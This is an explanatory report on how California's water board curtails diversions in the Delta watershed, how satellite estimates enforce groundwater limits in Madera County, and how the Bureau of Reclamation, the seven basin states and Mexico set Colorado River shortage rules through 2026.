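In August 2021 the State Water Resources Control Board ordered all holders of post-1914 water rights in the Delta watershed, many holders of older rights, and some riparian users to stop diverting water. The watershed covers about 40% of California. The Board's *Water Unavailability Methodology for the Delta Watershed* (2023) describes the new calculation used for the orders.

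The method divides the watershed into 20 smaller basins. It first compares supply and demand in each headwater basin, then passes on to the wider calculation only the demand that the basin can meet. In the tributary example, that would be 20 units instead of 50. Since January 2023, the method has also counted each user's demand only against water from that user's own basin and those upstream. Before that, demand on one tributary could cause cut-offs on another, even if those cut-offs would not have sent any water to the first.

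The Board still has to choose a forecast. The river has a 90% chance of carrying more water than the "90% exceedance" forecast and a 50% chance of carrying more than the "50% exceedance" forecast. Suppose these forecasts are 70 and 100 units for the river with three farms, and all the farms report their use correctly. C can irrigate under the 100-unit forecast but must stop under the 70-unit forecast, because A and B use all 70 units. If the Board chooses the higher forecast and only 70 units arrive, C may take water that belongs to A or B. The choice of forecast therefore determines whether holders of older or newer rights bear more of the risk.

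The Board used the 90% forecast in the summer of 2021, when conditions were getting drier, and generally used the 50% forecast in the wet season. Those are sensible choices, but senior and junior right holders could reasonably disagree about them.

The Board also changed how large a shortage had to be before it curtailed a right. In autumn 2021 it curtailed a right if the available supply could not meet all of its demand. From February 2022 it did so only if no water was left for that right. If A reported 60 units instead of 70, the calculation would leave 10 of the 30 units that C needs. C would have to stop pumping under the earlier rule but not under the later one.

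Several other assumptions lead to fewer cut-offs. The method counts about 4,000 small rights as using no water, and leaves out most places where a watermaster, an official who divides water under a court decision or agreement, reports use separately. After the 2016 dismissal, it made sense for the Board to avoid overstating demand. But if too many people keep pumping, a senior user downstream may go short, or the large state and federal reservoirs may have to release extra water to keep seawater out of the Delta. In the 2021 water year, the reservoirs released more than 2 million acre-feet (about 2.5 cubic kilometres) to meet requirements for water quality and flow, though unlawful pumping can explain only part of that.

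The Board publishes the spreadsheet, the graphs and the explanation of the method, and revises them after workshops and written comments. The change to how it treats tributaries came from such comments. An outsider could not have suggested a similar change to the ration card software in Telangana, because officials withheld its code.

Water users can ask for an exception, for example to supply minimum drinking water or to share a shortage under an agreement that saves as much water as the cut-offs would. They can also petition the State Water Resources Control Board to reconsider. Two Delta water agencies petitioned over the 2022 orders, and the Board's executive director rejected their petition in *Order WR 2023-0065-EXEC* (2023).

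### What users report

Most of the demand figures come from users' own reports for 2018. The Board chose that year because it was fairly dry and staff had checked the data. But the Board does not routinely verify reports when they arrive, and many users had not followed the measurement rules.

State law requires anyone with a right to divert more than 10 acre-feet of water a year to measure what they divert. The Board reviewed the 244 largest rights outside the central Delta that consume water. By March 2021, the holders of only 57% of these rights had both installed a measuring device and submitted its data for 2018 or 2019. Holders of another 27% had a device but had not submitted the data, 2% had proposed an alternative, and 14% had done none of these things. The Board thought smaller users might be doing even worse.

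Staff first reviewed about 580 records, which accounted for roughly 90% of the water but less than 10% of the users. They found misplaced decimal points, wrong units, and water reported under more than one right. Some users had reported water as consumed when it had run through a hydropower plant and back into the river. Others seemed to have entered the maximum their permit allowed because they had not measured their use. Any of these mistakes could produce farm A's inflated claim.

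The staff corrected what they could and contacted many users about the rest, but not everyone answered. By August 2022 they had extended the review to about 800 more records. Checking the largest users first was the right priority because an error in one of their reports can affect many people, but it left most users' figures unreviewed.

The Board also relied on users to report what kind of right they had. If a user claimed that a diversion was either riparian or pre-1914, the method treated it as riparian and put it ahead of all appropriative rights. Staff did not check these claims for accuracy, so a user with a weak riparian claim could gain by making it, at least until somebody investigated.

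Reports now go through CalWATRS, which the Board introduced in October 2025 to replace a database from 2006. Maven's Notebook's *From paper to progress* (2025) puts the whole project, which also includes digitizing paper records, at $60 million. The public can now look up rights by stream, watershed, water district or individual property, according to the State Water Resources Control Board's *California water rights management leaps forward with new reporting system*. That should help C's farmer find out what A has claimed.

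The Board expects more precise data, but it can't verify through an online form whether a pump took 40 units or 70. The reports also arrive long after the irrigation season ends. The State Water Resources Control Board's *California Water Accounting, Tracking, and Reporting System (CalWATRS)* sets a deadline of 31 January 2027 for the 2026 reports, with no penalty until after 1 March. During the last drought, the Board made the largest users report every month and predict their demand for the next month. It considers the shortage of gauges that transmit readings automatically one of the main limits on its data.

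### Groundwater limits from satellite images

The Board also plans to compare users' reports with data from OpenET, a public system that estimates evapotranspiration from satellite images. Madera County, in the San Joaquin Valley, already uses satellite estimates to enforce limits on groundwater, which many farms pump from unmetered wells.

Landowners in California can generally pump water from wells on their own land, whatever their place in the order of river rights. For decades, farmers in the valley pumped more than rain and rivers replaced. The state's Sustainable Groundwater Management Act of 2014 requires local agencies to correct this overpumping, by 2040 in the most overdrawn basins. Madera County, the agency for farmland outside the irrigation districts, gives growers an annual allowance based on their acreage and charges a penalty for exceeding it.

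The allowance covers the irrigation water that leaves a field as vapour. Satellites can't see this directly, so a model works it out from the energy the field receives:

energy used in evaporation = energy absorbed − heat entering the soil − heat warming the air

Evaporation cools a field, so if two similar fields get the same sunshine, the cooler one is probably losing more water. The model converts the energy used in evaporation into millimetres of water, uses weather data to fill in the days between clear images, and adds up the year's total. The final step is to subtract the water that came from rain.

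In an invented example, the satellite estimate of the water lost from a 40-hectare almond orchard is 1,100 millimetres, of which 150 came from rain and 950 from irrigation. If the irrigation allowance is 900, the grower is over by 50 millimetres, or 20 million litres across the orchard. But if the estimate is 5% too high, the orchard lost about 1,048 millimetres, of which 898 came from irrigation, so the grower was within the allowance and owes nothing.

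Errors of that size are common. *Assessing the accuracy of OpenET satellite-based evapotranspiration data to support water resource and land management applications* (Volk, Huntington and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenET with 152 ground stations across the United States, most of them towers that measure water vapour rising from the surrounding land. On cropland, the average monthly error was 15.8 millimetres, or 17% of the measured amount. OpenET's estimates were about 6% too low on average, which would favour growers.

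Monthly errors partly cancel over a year if some estimates are too high and others too low, but they add up if the estimates for an orchard are repeatedly wrong in the same direction, for example because its trees are young and widely spaced. A grower can't tell from an average across many stations which has happened. Madera County has also used commercial satellite services rather than OpenET, so the study is only a guide to the errors there.

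The county has let growers choose flow meters instead of satellite estimates. A meter is easier to check, but it also counts water that soaks back into the ground. If a grower pumps 1,050 millimetres and 100 soak back, the meter shows 1,050, while a perfect satellite estimate would show 950 of irrigation water. The grower and the county have to agree on how much water returned to the aquifer before they can use either figure to dispute the other.

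Some mistakes are easy to prove. A map can show that the county drew a field's boundary in the wrong place, and a rain gauge can show that it subtracted too little rain. But a grower who thinks the model is wrong about the trees needs measurements from the orchard itself. A large farming company may be able to pay for a research-grade station, but a family with 40 hectares probably can't.

### Claims that seniority leaves out

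Prior appropriation favours people who started taking water early, and whoever now holds their rights. The practical case for it is that someone who built a canal or planted an orchard could rely on the supply, and newcomers knew that they would have to stop first. But the rule gives no weight to what the water is for, so a correct calculation could let Farm A flood a pasture while Farm C lost an orchard.

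California's system of appropriative rights also rewards taking water out of a river. Tribes had fished California's rivers long before 1914, but leaving water in the river for salmon did not create an appropriative right. Federal law reserves water for Tribal reservations, often with a priority as old as the reservation. That helps only Tribes that have reservation land, and many of them have had to go to court to establish how much water they are owed.

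The Delta method treats drinking water as an exception to the cut-offs. Staff found that the exceptions for basic health and safety mostly involved negligible amounts of water, and left them out of the demand figures. Meeting people's most urgent needs therefore takes very little water from other users.

The groundwater law exempts most households with their own wells from metering, but a shallow well can still run dry when nearby farms pump from deeper ones. Madera County's allowances could eventually stabilize the water table but still let it fall below some household wells before 2040. Those families would need a rule limiting how far the water table can fall, or a neighbour who pays to deepen their wells.

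The Delta method does not include fish among the users, and the Board did not use it to make water available for the environment. The Board protects fish through separate river flow rules and some emergency regulations. In 2020 an appeal court upheld regulations that had stopped all diversions from Deer Creek at certain times to protect threatened fish. Stanford's Water in the West reports that in 2024 a judge upheld higher flow standards for salmon and steelhead trout on the lower San Joaquin and three tributaries. The judge rejected challenges from water districts that wanted to give up less water and from environmental groups that wanted the districts to give up more.

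The Board can also relax these protections in a drought. In 2021 and 2022 it temporarily let the state and federal reservoirs release less water than the Delta's flow and water quality rules required, partly to save water for later, including cold water that fish need in summer. Farm A's 1890 right would have kept the same priority throughout.

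## Reservoir rules for the Colorado River

In California's river basins, the law sets the order in which users lose water. On the Colorado River, it sets only part of that order, and seven states and the federal government bargain over much of the rest. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the largest dams, simulates how a proposed rule would affect the reservoirs and uses an optimizer to look for rules that might work better. Machine learning has at most a small role, in studying the conditions under which a rule fails.

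The river supplies nearly 40 million people and irrigates 5.5 million acres (2.2 million hectares), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River* (2026).

### More water on paper than in the river

The Colorado River Compact of 1922 divides the river at Lee Ferry, in northern Arizona. Colorado, Wyoming, Utah and New Mexico form the Upper Basin, and Arizona, California and Nevada form the Lower Basin. Each basin may use 7.5 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres), and the Lower Basin may use another million. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico 1.5 million a year. These allocations total 16.5 million acre-feet a year, or 17.5 million with the Lower Basin's extra million.

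The river has rarely carried that much. The estimates in the table don't all cover the same stretch of river, so small differences between them mean little.

| Estimate | Years covered | Million acre-feet a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delph Carpenter, a Compact negotiator | Not stated | 17.5 at Lee Ferry, 20.5 in total |
| Arthur Powell Davis, Reclamation Service, 1923 | 1903–1920 | 18.1 |
| Average flow assumed for the Compact | The record used at the time | 16.4 |
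| Herman Stabler, US Geological Survey, 1923 | 1878–1920 | 14.3 |
| Later record | 1906–2024 | 14.6 |
| Later record | 2000–2024 | 12.4 |
| Latest seven years | To 2026 | 10.3 |

Carpenter's figures come from the University of Colorado Boulder's *Science Be Dammed*, and the last row comes from the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026).

Eric Kuhn, a retired water manager, and the writer John Fleck argue in The Revelator that decision-makers chose not to use data showing a much smaller river before the 18 years they relied on. Their 2019 book, *Science Be Dammed*, rejects the usual explanation that the negotiators were unlucky because the years they had measured were wet. In slides based on the book, Kuhn (2019) quotes the government hydrologist Eugene Clyde LaRue, who warned in 1916 that the river could not irrigate all the suitable land in its basin. At the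 negotiators' first meeting, in January 1922, Davis told them that it could. Cronkite News explains that assuming a larger river also made the deal easier to sell at home, because no state had to give up its plans.

Kuhn (2021) places Stabler's estimate in 1923 and LaRue's fuller one in 1925, both after the negotiators had signed. LaRue's 1916 warning was available to them, but it didn't include an estimate of how much water they could safely divide. The charge is stronger against Congress, which approved the Compact in 1928. By then it had both estimates and a review by William Sibert, a retired military engineer, who also concluded that the river was smaller. The Congressional Research Service still describes the 16.4 million figure as based on the record available at the time, which is true of the river gauges but leaves out the other evidence.

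The 7.5 million figure was a compromise. Eos' *Fixing the Flawed Colorado River Compact* reports that the Upper Basin's negotiators had argued for 6.5 million, roughly half the flow at Yuma, near the Mexican border.

When the Upper Basin states divided their share in 1948, they were unsure how much water would be left for them, so they used percentages. Colorado gets 51.75% of whatever is available. The Lower Basin's shares are fixed amounts that total 7.5 million acre-feet, however little water the river carries.

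The two basins also disagree about who bears the loss when the river shrinks. Under the Compact, the Upper Basin states must not cause the flow at Lee Ferry "to be depleted below" 75 million acre-feet over any ten years. Johnson and Pereira argue in *Setting the Table* (2026) that this is in effect a duty to deliver the water, so a lower total is a violation whatever the cause. On the other reading, "depleted" covers only water that people take, and the Upper Basin doesn't have to make up for water lost to a warmer climate. Johnson's law firm represents the district that brings Colorado River water to central Arizona, which would gain from the first reading.

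If the river carries 10.3 million acre-feet a year and 7.5 million must pass Lee Ferry, the Upper Basin can use at most 2.8 million, and less if it must also contribute water for Mexico. A better flow forecast would not settle whether the Compact requires 7.5 million to pass Lee Ferry.

### From river flows to shortages

The Bureau's long-term planning model, the Colorado River Simulation System (CRSS), tracks the water in the reservoirs. It takes a sequence of river flows, adds the inflow to each reservoir, subtracts evaporation and releases, and applies the operating rule to the new level. The two most important reservoirs are Lake Powell, just above Lee Ferry, and Lake Mead, which supplies the Lower Basin and Mexico.

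A shortage rule sets how much water deliveries are cut at different levels of Lake Mead. In a simplified example, the lake starts with 7.5 million acre-feet, which puts its surface 1,050 feet above sea level. Each year it loses 0.5 million acre-feet to evaporation, and users are entitled to 9 million. The table compares full deliveries with a rule that cuts them by 1.5 million acre-feet in both years.

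| Million acre-feet in Lake Mead | Full deliveries | Deliveries cut by 1.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| After a year with 7.5 million of inflow | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| After a second year with 6.0 million | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The lake holds about 4.3 million acre-feet at an elevation of 1,000 feet, so it stays above that level with the cut but falls below it with full deliveries. If the drier year came first, full deliveries would take the lake below 1,000 feet a year earlier, even with the same average inflow. The Bureau therefore needs to test a rule on many sequences of flows.

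The Bureau needs a second rule to divide the total cut among users, because the lake rises by the same amount whether the water is withheld from Phoenix or from a farm in California.

Lake Mead's level can also overstate the protection against shortage. Since 2007, Lower Basin users have been able to leave conserved water in the lake and withdraw it later. At the end of 2025, this water came to 3.33 million acre-feet, about a third of the lake. A rule based only on the level counts it as a reserve, although its owners can take it out.

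The two basins also report their use differently. Only the Upper Basin's figures include evaporation from the main reservoirs. The Lower Basin has reported using less than 7.5 million acre-feet, but its use and losses together exceed that amount. Someone comparing the two reports without knowing this would overestimate how much water the Lower Basin has to spare.

The Bureau relies on a monthly forecast called the 24-Month Study for decisions about the next two years. Under the rules that expire at the end of 2026, the August forecast of Lake Powell's level on 1 January set the planned release for the following year. The plan for 2026 was 7.48 million acre-feet. After a very dry winter, the Bureau cut the release to as little as 6 million acre-feet to keep Lake Powell high enough to run its hydroelectric plant, so Lake Mead got less water.

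### Searching for rules and scoring them

Nobody knows how likely the Colorado River is to have another seven years like the last seven. Smith, Zagona and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, describe this as "deep uncertainty", in which planners can't determine the odds of different futures and also disagree about their goals. The Bureau of Reclamation has chosen a method called many-objective robust decision making, which tests rules in a wide range of futures without first deciding which are likely. One reason, according to the Bureau's *Post-2026 Integrated Technical Education Workgroup Session 6* (2023), is that probabilities can make a risk look smaller than it is.

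*Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin* (2023) shows how the method works for Lake Mead. A search program called Borg proposes a rule that sets how much to cut water deliveries at different lake levels. The Colorado River Simulation System (CRSS) simulates the rule and scores it on eight objectives. Borg then combines and alters the better rules to make new ones, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. The search ended with 463 Pareto-efficient rules, so choosing one over another meant doing worse on at least one objective.

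The researchers then ran every rule through 500 futures. The river flows came from past measurements, reconstructions of earlier centuries and climate projections. Upper Basin demand ranged from 4.2 to 6 million acre-feet a year, and the reservoirs started anywhere from nearly empty to mostly full.

A rule is robust if it does well across these futures, but there are many ways to define "well". The table shows an invented example with two rules and four futures. One rule starts cutting deliveries early, and the other waits until the lake is low.

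| Average yearly shortage, in thousand acre-feet | Early cuts | Late cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Wet future | 300 | 100 |
| Average future | 550 | 300 |
| Dry future | 650 | 550 |
| Very dry future | 900 | 1,100 |
| **Futures with a shortage below 600** | 2 of 4 | **3 of 4** |
| **Shortage in the worst future** | **900** | 1,100 |

Late cuts are better if the goal is to keep the shortage below 600,000 acre-feet in as many futures as possible. Early cuts are better if the goal is to limit the damage in the worst future. They are also better if the threshold is raised to a million acre-feet, because they keep the shortage below it in four futures, compared with three for late cuts.

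The real rules gave similar results. The researchers first looked for rules that kept Lake Mead above 1,000 feet at least 90% of the time, kept Lake Powell above 3,490 feet at least 95% of the time, and held the average Lower Basin shortage below 600,000 acre-feet a year. Fourteen rules met each of these standards in at least 70% of the futures, and no other rule beat them on all three. But for five of the 14, the largest cut in any single year was about a million acre-feet larger than for the others. A planner who used only the three original standards could have picked one of those five without knowing about the larger cuts.

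From the remaining nine rules, the researchers chose rule 402 for keeping more water in the reservoirs, rule 364 for its low average shortage, and two rules that fell in between. A city worried about an empty reservoir might prefer rule 402, and a farm district that wants its full delivery in most years might prefer rule 364.

The three standards came from a 2018 study by Elliot Alexander, which also describes the eight objectives, three for the Upper Basin and five for the Lower Basin. The objectives cover lake levels, releases and the size, frequency and length of shortages. None measures harm to fish, Tribal access to water or deliveries to Mexico, so Borg could discard a rule that was better for fish if another rule did better on the eight objectives.

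People may also change their minds once they see the alternatives. In an earlier workshop cited in the study, seven of nine water managers chose different rules when they could see four objectives instead of two. This is a good reason to let people explore the results before asking what they want, although doing so gives some influence to whoever chooses which objectives to show.

### A tool open to anyone

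The Bureau of Reclamation, with the University of Colorado and the company Virga Labs, put much of this system online as the *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool*. Anyone can register, design a rule for Lakes Powell and Mead, and run it on the Bureau's model. The tool offers more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, demand and starting conditions, and users can see how their rule performs and which kinds of future make it fail.

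Smith and Bonham (2025), in *The Colorado River Basin Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool*, count seven ways to set releases from Lake Powell and eight ways to set Lower Basin deliveries, or 56 combinations. Users have much more say about what counts as success than in the 2023 study because they can choose from more than 100 performance measures, though the Bureau and its partners built that list.

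The tool doesn't show who designed a rule, so a state can test a concession without revealing that it might accept one. The Bureau also added rules found by Borg, partly to provide "cover" for the rules users designed. Slides from the Water Resources Research Center (2024) at the University of Arizona show hundreds of these optimized rules alongside rules from users.

Training sessions were open to Tribes, states, cities, irrigation districts, environmental groups and federal agencies, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Integrated Technical Education Workgroup*. That is far more access than Telangana gave anyone outside the government. But the tool leaves out voluntary conservation, the operation of other reservoirs, and how a shortage is divided among users. So a Tribe or farm district could learn how often the Lower Basin would face a shortage of a million acre-feet, but not how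 much of its own water it would lose.

Some evidence suggests that people used the tool for real decisions. Smith and Bonham report that environmental groups, the National Park Service and the US Fish and Wildlife Service used it to prepare their contributions to the environmental review. University of Colorado Boulder's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool to be presented at WaterSciCon24* (2024) adds that it played a part in the negotiations. The Bureau said it would use the tool to help develop and compare the alternatives in the review. However, Smith and Bonham don't identify any alternative that changed because of a user's findings, and the tool's anonymity would make such an influence hard to trace.

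### What the states bargained over

The states had to agree on new rules before the old ones expired, and in March 2024 each basin sent the Bureau its own proposal. The proposals were close on the first 1.5 million acre-feet of yearly cuts, which both assigned to downstream users. The Lower Basin wanted the two basins to split the next 2.4 million acre-feet equally in the driest conditions, with Mexico's share counted toward the Lower Basin's half. The Upper Basin wanted the Lower Basin to take all the cuts, up to 3 million acre-feet a year.

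The Upper Basin could argue that it has no reservoir like Lake Mead above most of its farms and already runs short in dry years, while the Lower Basin could cite the 75 million acre-feet in the Compact. A simulation can calculate the lake levels under either plan, but both sides could accept the results and still disagree about who should take less water.

The states never reached a deal, as Winslow (2026) reported in *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*. The Bureau published a draft environmental review with five alternatives in January 2026 and received 18,127 comments, more than 17,000 of them form letters. The final review followed in July. On 21 August the Interior Department (2026) adopted a ten-year framework and detailed rules for 2027 and 2028, which took effect on 1 October.

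The three Lower Basin states did agree among themselves, and the federal plan uses their May 2026 proposal to cut 1.25 million acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028. The table compares their division of the cut with a division in proportion to each state's share, which the Supreme Court mentioned as a valid option in 1963.

| State | Yearly share (acre-feet) | Agreed cut | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
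| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 (27%) | 467,000 (17%) |
| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 (10%) | 733,000 (17%) |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 (17%) | 50,000 (17%) |

Arizona accepted more than a proportional cut because its legal position is weak. In 1968 Congress authorized the Central Arizona Project, the canal that supplies Phoenix and Tucson, on condition that California's 4.4 million acre-feet would come first in a shortage. Under strict priority, California could keep its full share until the canal's supply had been cut to zero. California gave up some of this advantage, but less than a proportional split would have required. A bill in Congress, H.R. 7078, would replace the canal's low priority with proportional cuts.

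If forecasts show Lake Mead falling below 1,010 feet, the Bureau will consult the parties and can raise the total cut to 3.6 million acre-feet, including Mexico's share. The additional cuts to the states would follow priority unless the states agree otherwise, so they would affect Arizona and Nevada most. The Upper Basin faces no mandatory cuts. The plan assumes that the Upper Basin will voluntarily save 200,000 acre-feet a year but does not specify which states will do so. The federal plan is much closer to the Upper Basin's proposal on the question that divided the basins in 2024.

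The Upper Basin loses some control over its stored water when Lake Powell is below 3,525 feet. The Bureau can then move water down from upstream reservoirs, as it did in 2026 with about a million acre-feet from Flaming Gorge, on the Utah-Wyoming border. The water is supposed to be replaced when conditions improve.

Physical limits explain part of the plan. Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity when Lake Powell, the reservoir behind it, is below 3,490 feet, and the Bureau aims to keep the lake at least 20 feet above that level. It can cut releases to 5 million acre-feet a year if necessary. But how much risk to take with the dam is still a choice. The Lower Basin asked the Bureau to study changes to the dam that would let water through at lower lake levels, and the final review didn't include any.

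Low releases could also make the dispute over Lee Ferry urgent. Ten years of releases at 6 million acre-feet a year would total 60 million, far below the Compact's 75 million, and the small inflows below the dam would not make up the difference.

The final plan is harder to simulate than the alternatives in the draft because it sets wide ranges and leaves many decisions to consultations every two years or in an emergency. To test it, a modeller has to guess what officials will decide. Flexibility makes sense for a river this unpredictable, but users can't read their future cuts from a table, as they could under the 2007 rules.

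### Tribes, Mexico, farms, cities and fish

The Compact's negotiators divided the river between the two basins but did not address Tribal rights. The basin now has 30 federally recognized Tribes. As of 2020, they held rights to divert about 3.4 million acre-feet a year, often with higher priority than other users. Earlier studies found that they used just over half of what they held. Eleven Tribes still had unsettled claims in early 2026. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government has no general duty to secure water for Tribes beyond what their treaties require.

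When a Tribe doesn't use all of its water, other people generally use the rest. Tribal rights come out of the states' shares, so a Tribe that builds a pipeline for its own water can leave less for its neighbours. A model that projects past use into the future would treat a Tribe's lack of a pipeline as low demand.

The new framework creates a federal pool of 450,000 to a million acre-feet, partly to make up for Tribal shortages. The pool will be unavailable when Lake Mead is below 1,000 feet, which is when Tribes are most likely to need it.

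Mexico wasn't a party to the Compact, but the 1944 treaty gives it a stronger position than most American users have. In an extraordinary drought, the United States can reduce Mexico's deliveries only in proportion to cuts in its own use. In September 2026 the two countries signed Minute 334, an agreement under the treaty in which Mexico accepted a cut of 250,000 acre-feet a year, or 17% of its 1.5 million.

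Farms consumed 52% of the basin's water between 2000 and 2019, and cities and industry 18%. Most of the rest evaporated or was lost in other ways. But Hager (2026) reports in *None for Utah, but big cuts for Arizona* that the new cuts will hit cities around Phoenix and Tucson hardest, because they depend on the low-priority canal. Cuts for the whole state will increase by 48%, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026).

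Payments have made earlier cuts easier to accept. In a 2023 deal, the Lower Basin states promised to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, and the federal government agreed to pay for 2.3 million of them. One part of the programme offered users $330 to $400 for each acre-foot they left in Lake Mead. Such payments let farmers show how much they value their water, as a market does, but a farm worker who loses a season's work has no water to sell. In 2026 the Interior Department's inspector general criticized the lack of public information about how the money was spent.

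The river's fish had no legal protection when engineers built most of the dams. Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, the Bureau now has to check whether its plans threaten protected species. For the 2026 review, the US Geological Survey also modelled how each alternative would affect sand in the Grand Canyon, including the size of sandbars and how often the Bureau could release controlled floods (*Modeled sand transport, sandbar volumes, and reservoir operations for the Colorado River*, 2026). In August the Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the 2027–28 plan was unlikely to jeopardize any protected species. A plan can meet this minimum standard and still leave the river in poor condition.

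In Mexico, where the river once reached the sea, small deliveries of water to chosen sites have done more for wildlife than a large release down the channel did in 2014. The Colorado River Research Group reports that restoration teams had revived 559 hectares by December 2025, and that birds, beavers and bobcats had returned. The agreements that provided the water have expired, and the researchers hope the work will continue under Minute 334.

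### The lawsuits

Nevada sued the Interior Department in August 2026, arguing that the department misapplied the law governing the river, considered too narrow a range of alternatives and failed to respond properly to comments. Arizona asked to join the case in October (Casanova 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). The state says the cuts would devastate its economy (Myskow 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*). By December Arizona was part of the case, and the district that runs the Central Arizona Project was waiting for the court's permission to join.

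A court can examine whether the Bureau studied enough alternatives and explained its choice, and the published models give the states plenty of material for that argument. But winning would not produce more water. Experts interviewed by Thakore (2026) in *Everyone loses if the Colorado River compact heads to Supreme Court* worry that litigation will be expensive and achieve little. Klepp (2026) reported in *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit* that the government asked for more time in early November. By then the new rules were in force, and Arizona's cities had less than two months to prepare for the 2027 cuts.
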